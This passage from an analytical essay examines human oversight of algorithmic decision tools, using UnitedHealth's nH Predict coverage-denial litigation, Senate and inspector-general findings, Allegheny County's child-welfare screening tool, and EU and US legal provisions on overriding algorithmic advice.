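UnitedHealth rejects this account. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth business that includes naviHealth, said the tool doesn't make coverage decisions. The spokesperson said it is "used as a guide" to what care a patient may need, and that decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. UnitedHealth Group denied any liability to the plaintiffs in its *Second Amended Answer to Amended Complaint* in September 2026.

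This reply and the reported target could both be true. An employee could make every final decision and still follow the forecast on when a stay ends, because their job depends on matching it. Knowing who signed a denial is therefore not enough to tell how much employees relied on the forecast. It would be better to measure how far the forecast moved them from their first judgements.

### The Senate inquiry

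*Refusal of Recovery*, published in October 2024 by the majority staff of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examines the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. The staff reviewed more than 280,000 pages of company documents and found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for nursing facilities more than doubled in the two years after its parent company bought naviHealth. Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana increasingly deploy AI and deny post-acute care claims* reports that the staff also found that in 2022 UnitedHealthcare denied requests for care after a hospital stay at three times its overall denial rate, and Humana, which also used naviHealth, did so at 16 times its own overall rate.

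These findings about denials don't isolate the effect of nH Predict. UnitedHealth acquired a whole company along with the software, and that company's people and procedures could have raised the denial rate on their own.

In a follow-up letter from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley write that employees "may have been pressured" to follow machine recommendations, although every insurer insisted that human reviewers made all final denials. The senators also note that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for nursing facilities was 12.6% in 2022 and 12.9% in June 2024. They ask what the company has done since October 2025 to stop predictive tools from unduly influencing clinicians.

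### What successful appeals can show

The "90% error rate" that posts about the case often attribute to nH Predict comes from the lawsuit, which alleges that about 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's inspector general's office (HHS OIG), gives official figures for a related decision, whether to approve a patient's admission to a nursing facility in the first place. In June 2024, 19 insurers denied 12% of these requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those they appealed.

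The table applies both sets of figures to 10,000 denials, assuming that the lawsuit's 0.2% refers to patients the insurer had denied and that every reversal corrected a mistake.

| | Lawsuit's figures | Inspector general's figures |
|---|---:|---:|
| Appealed | 20 | 1,800 |
| Reversed on appeal | 18 | 1,710 |
| Never appealed | 9,980 | 8,200 |
| Lowest possible share of denials that were wrong | 0.18% | 17.1% |
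| Highest possible share | 99.98% | 99.1% |

This is the selective labels problem again, because an appeal reveals the answer only for contested cases. People with strong cases have more reason to appeal, so the uncontested denials may have been more defensible. But the sickest patients may be the least able to fight an insurer, and if so, those denials could be just as bad. The lawsuit's figure alone is therefore almost no guide to the tool's overall error rate. The official figure is more useful because it implies that at least one denial in six was wrong by the insurers' own later judgement.

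Healthcare Dive gives reversal rates of only 36% for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation, so the 95% rate for nursing facilities is a reason for concern. But that rate may partly reflect how readily insurers grant appeals. The senators' letter puts UnitedHealthcare's reversal rate at 99.7%, about what one would see if the company granted every appeal, perhaps because fighting them cost more than it saved.

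The reversals are also hard to connect to nH Predict. HHS OIG found that insurers reversed 97% of the appealed denials that naviHealth had issued. naviHealth handled half of all requests and denied 14% of those, so it issued about 58% of all denials. If patients appealed its denials as often as other reviewers' denials, the reversal rate for the other reviewers was about 92%, so nearly every appeal succeeded regardless of who had issued the denial.

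HEALTH CARE un-covered argues that the errors run overwhelmingly towards denying necessary care. Appeals can't show that, because only denials are appealed. The insurers' trade group makes the opposite complaint in InsuranceNewsNet's *Report finds high denial rates at UnitedHealth, two other Medicare Advantage plans*, citing an older estimate that traditional Medicare spent $5.7 billion in 2013 on inpatient rehabilitation that wasn't reasonable and necessary. Insurers have a reason to check these requests, but that doesn't excuse denying one that meets Medicare's criteria. The inspector general's conclusion that some patients initially missed out on necessary care seems right.

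### The Lokken lawsuit in late 2026

The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023 and hope to represent many other members. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim let their breach-of-contract claims continue. The court later refused UnitedHealth's request to divide the exchange of evidence into stages.

On 9 March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over more documents (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The plaintiffs can get material on how nH Predict works and whether UnitedHealth designed it to replace doctors' decisions. According to National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer's Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026), the judge refused two of the plaintiffs' seven requests, including the one about employees' incentives for using the tool. Becker's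 *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that six of the seven were granted at least in part. If the National Law Review is right, the plaintiffs were denied what may be the most direct evidence of how the company treated staff who departed from the tool's forecast.

Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify a class, and the case is expected to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may slip. According to the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026), on 1 September the magistrate judge let UnitedHealth add a defence, gave the plaintiffs' experts another month, and told the parties to propose new deadlines. No court has yet found that nH Predict caused a wrongful denial or that UnitedHealth broke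 its contracts.

A win for the plaintiffs might not show that the forecasts were wrong, either. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that members overpaid for their insurance because UnitedHealth promised them a proper review of claims and used nH Predict instead. On that theory, even a member whose stay ended on the right day overpaid, because the promised review never took place.

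### Racial disparity with and without workers' discretion

In the Lokken case, nobody outside the company can yet compare what staff decided with what the tool alone would have done. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) makes that comparison for the AFST, Allegheny County's child welfare screening tool, using four years of hotline decisions. Following the tool alone would have produced a 20-percentage-point gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children. With workers making the final decisions, the gap was 9 points. In interviews, workers said they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for the tool's limitations.

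The gap may be larger because the county calculated risk for households. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) cites research by Gerchick and colleagues, who argue that this makes families "risky by association". A child can get a high score because of someone else in the home.

The main difficulty with the comparison is that the AFST never decided alone, so the researchers had to convert its scores into decisions with a rule of their own. A different cut-off would give a different gap. When the Associated Press asked about the research in 2022, county officials called it "hypothetical" and pointed out that workers can always override the tool. "Hypothetical" is a fair criticism of the 20-point figure, but the point about overrides tends to support the study, which found that they made a difference.

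Saxena and Guha say workers reduced bias by overriding erroneous decisions, but the two gaps don't show that the overridden decisions were erroneous. If workers had ignored the tool in a random half of cases and drawn lots instead, they would also have cut the gap from 20 points to 10. A smaller gap therefore doesn't prove that workers judged individual children's cases well. Workers might have left some white children in danger, or spared some Black families a pointless investigation, and the rates would look the same either way. Still, if the county had held its workers strictly to the score, Black families would probably have faced a larger share of the investigations.

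### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the person nearest to it can take the blame despite having had little control over it, and that this protects the system and whoever built it. Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this problem, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

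An insurer would create the conditions Elish describes if it set a target for matching a forecast and also insisted that people make all final denials. The reviewer's name would be on the denial, even though the target strongly influenced it. So far, reviewers have mostly avoided blame, as the Lokken plaintiffs sued the companies rather than any reviewer. The mock-jury experiments suggest that individuals are more exposed to blame in medicine, where patients can sue a doctor personally.

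Lack of control excuses only some people who follow bad advice. A screener who could have closed a report with one click, but never read the file, had plenty of control. A nurse who asked for permission to override an alert and didn't get it has a better defence. An employer investigating a mistake should therefore find out how difficult or risky it would have been for the person to override the tool at that moment.

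Staff also need to know how the tool works and where it is weak. Kawakami and colleagues interviewed Allegheny screeners, who received so little information about how the AFST worked that, as Saxena and Guha report, they turned learning about it into a game. It would be unreasonable to blame them for missing a weakness that nobody had explained.

Carrying out a decision they believe is wrong harms staff even when no one blames them for it. In 1984 the philosopher Andrew Jameton introduced the term "moral distress" for what nurses experience when they know the right thing to do but their institution makes it nearly impossible. The nurses who described following or resisting sepsis protocols were in situations like this. Their accounts don't show how common such distress is, and a person can feel it even when the tool was right. Holding people to a tool still harms them in this way, and accuracy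 measures don't include that harm.

Staff also face more ordinary burdens. During two years of fieldwork at a child welfare agency, Saxena and Guha found that caseworkers had to do extra "repair work" when algorithms disrupted decisions and administrative procedures, but were given no extra time or resources for it. An agency that measures only the time a tool saves will miss this work.

### Faults that agreement hides

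Overrides are also one way an organisation finds out that a tool has stopped working. Suppose staff handle 2,000 cases a month with a tool whose advice is always right, until a software fault makes it wrong in 100 of them. In one office, staff are free to override the tool, and do so for 10% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice. In another, pressure to follow the tool has cut those rates to 1% and 6%.

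| | Free to override | Pressed to agree |
|---|---:|---:|
| Overrides in a month before the fault | 200 | 20 |
| Overrides in a month after the fault | 250 | 25 |
| Wrong advice that staff followed | 40 | 94 |
| Agreement with the tool after the fault | 87.5% | 98.75% |

An extra 50 overrides would stand out in the first office, where chance alone typically moves the monthly count by about 13. In the second, the count often varies by four or five, so five more would be hard to notice. Its manager could easily take the agreement rate of nearly 99% as a sign that the tool was working well.

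The second office makes fewer mistakes overall, 113 against 230, because its staff reject much less good advice, so pressure isn't necessarily bad for the average decision. The office could get this benefit and still keep the evidence by asking staff to record their disagreement before following the tool. It would then have 250 recorded disagreements to investigate. This only works if staff believe that nobody will use the record against them.

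The screeners' decisions in Allegheny County showed signs of the software fault only because the screeners did not always follow the number on the screen.

Targets such as naviHealth's could hide errors even more thoroughly. Suppose a tool forecasts 16 days for a patient who needs 30, and the insurer stops paying on day 16. The insurer's payment records then show a 16-day stay, so the forecast looks perfect, and a tool retrained on those records will forecast 16 days again. Appeals are among the few sources of evidence that could expose the mistake, so they deserve attention despite the selection problem.

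### Legal protections

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override its output in any case. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to give them the necessary training, authority and support. An employer that disciplined people whenever they departed from a score would have trouble showing that it had given them that authority.

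These duties don't apply yet because a law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

American rules mostly concern who may deny care. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, requires a licensed physician or another qualified professional to decide whether care is medically necessary. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each denial based on medical necessity, using independent medical judgement. Neither law would have helped Lokken much, because federal law displaces most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans. Federal guidance from February 2024, which is closer to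 his case, lets a plan use an algorithm to predict the length of a stay but not end care on the prediction alone.

None of these provisions directly forbids employers from penalising overrides. Article 87 of the AI Act protects people who report breaches of the Act, and California has long protected health workers who complain about unsafe care. But a nurse who dismisses an alert without also reporting a breach or filing a complaint may not be covered. A manager can also still count how often a reviewer disagrees with the tool, even if the reviewer has a legal duty to use independent judgement.

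### Discretion limited by review

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for such oversight. Green doubts that they protect people at all. He argues that overseers are generally unable to do what the policies ask of them, such as spotting a bad recommendation. He also argues that the policies make matters worse, because a government can answer criticism of a flawed tool by saying that a human has the final word, which shifts responsibility from agencies and vendors to frontline staff.

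The evidence on whether people can catch a tool's mistakes is more mixed than Green's first premise suggests. The Allegheny screeners often caught its mistakes, while most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm. His second point applies whenever an organisation relies on a human safeguard it hasn't tested, even if people are sometimes good at oversight. Insurers who answer questions about an algorithm by pointing to human reviewers are open to that criticism.

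Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm before they adopt it, with evidence that any human oversight works, and then submit the plan for public approval. This order seems sensible, and it would keep some bad tools out of use. But someone still has to be able to depart from the advice, because a good tool can develop a fault later and a family's circumstances can change on the day of the call.

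A common worry is that staff who are free to override the tool will do so badly, as many judges did. Review can limit the damage without making overrides difficult. Staff could override on their own authority with a sentence of explanation, and an experienced colleague could later examine a random sample of decisions without knowing how they turned out. People whose overrides repeatedly fail that review would get training or lose some discretion. Irreversible decisions, such as removing a child, could need a second opinion whatever the tool recommends.

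Saxena and Guha describe a simple algorithmic tool, built around caseworkers' judgement, that led to better outcomes for families, but the agency had to invest heavily in the conditions for using it properly. A review of staff decisions also has to sample those that agreed with the tool. An insurer that reviewed only the patient stays that ran past the forecast would never examine a stay that followed the forecast and ended too soon.
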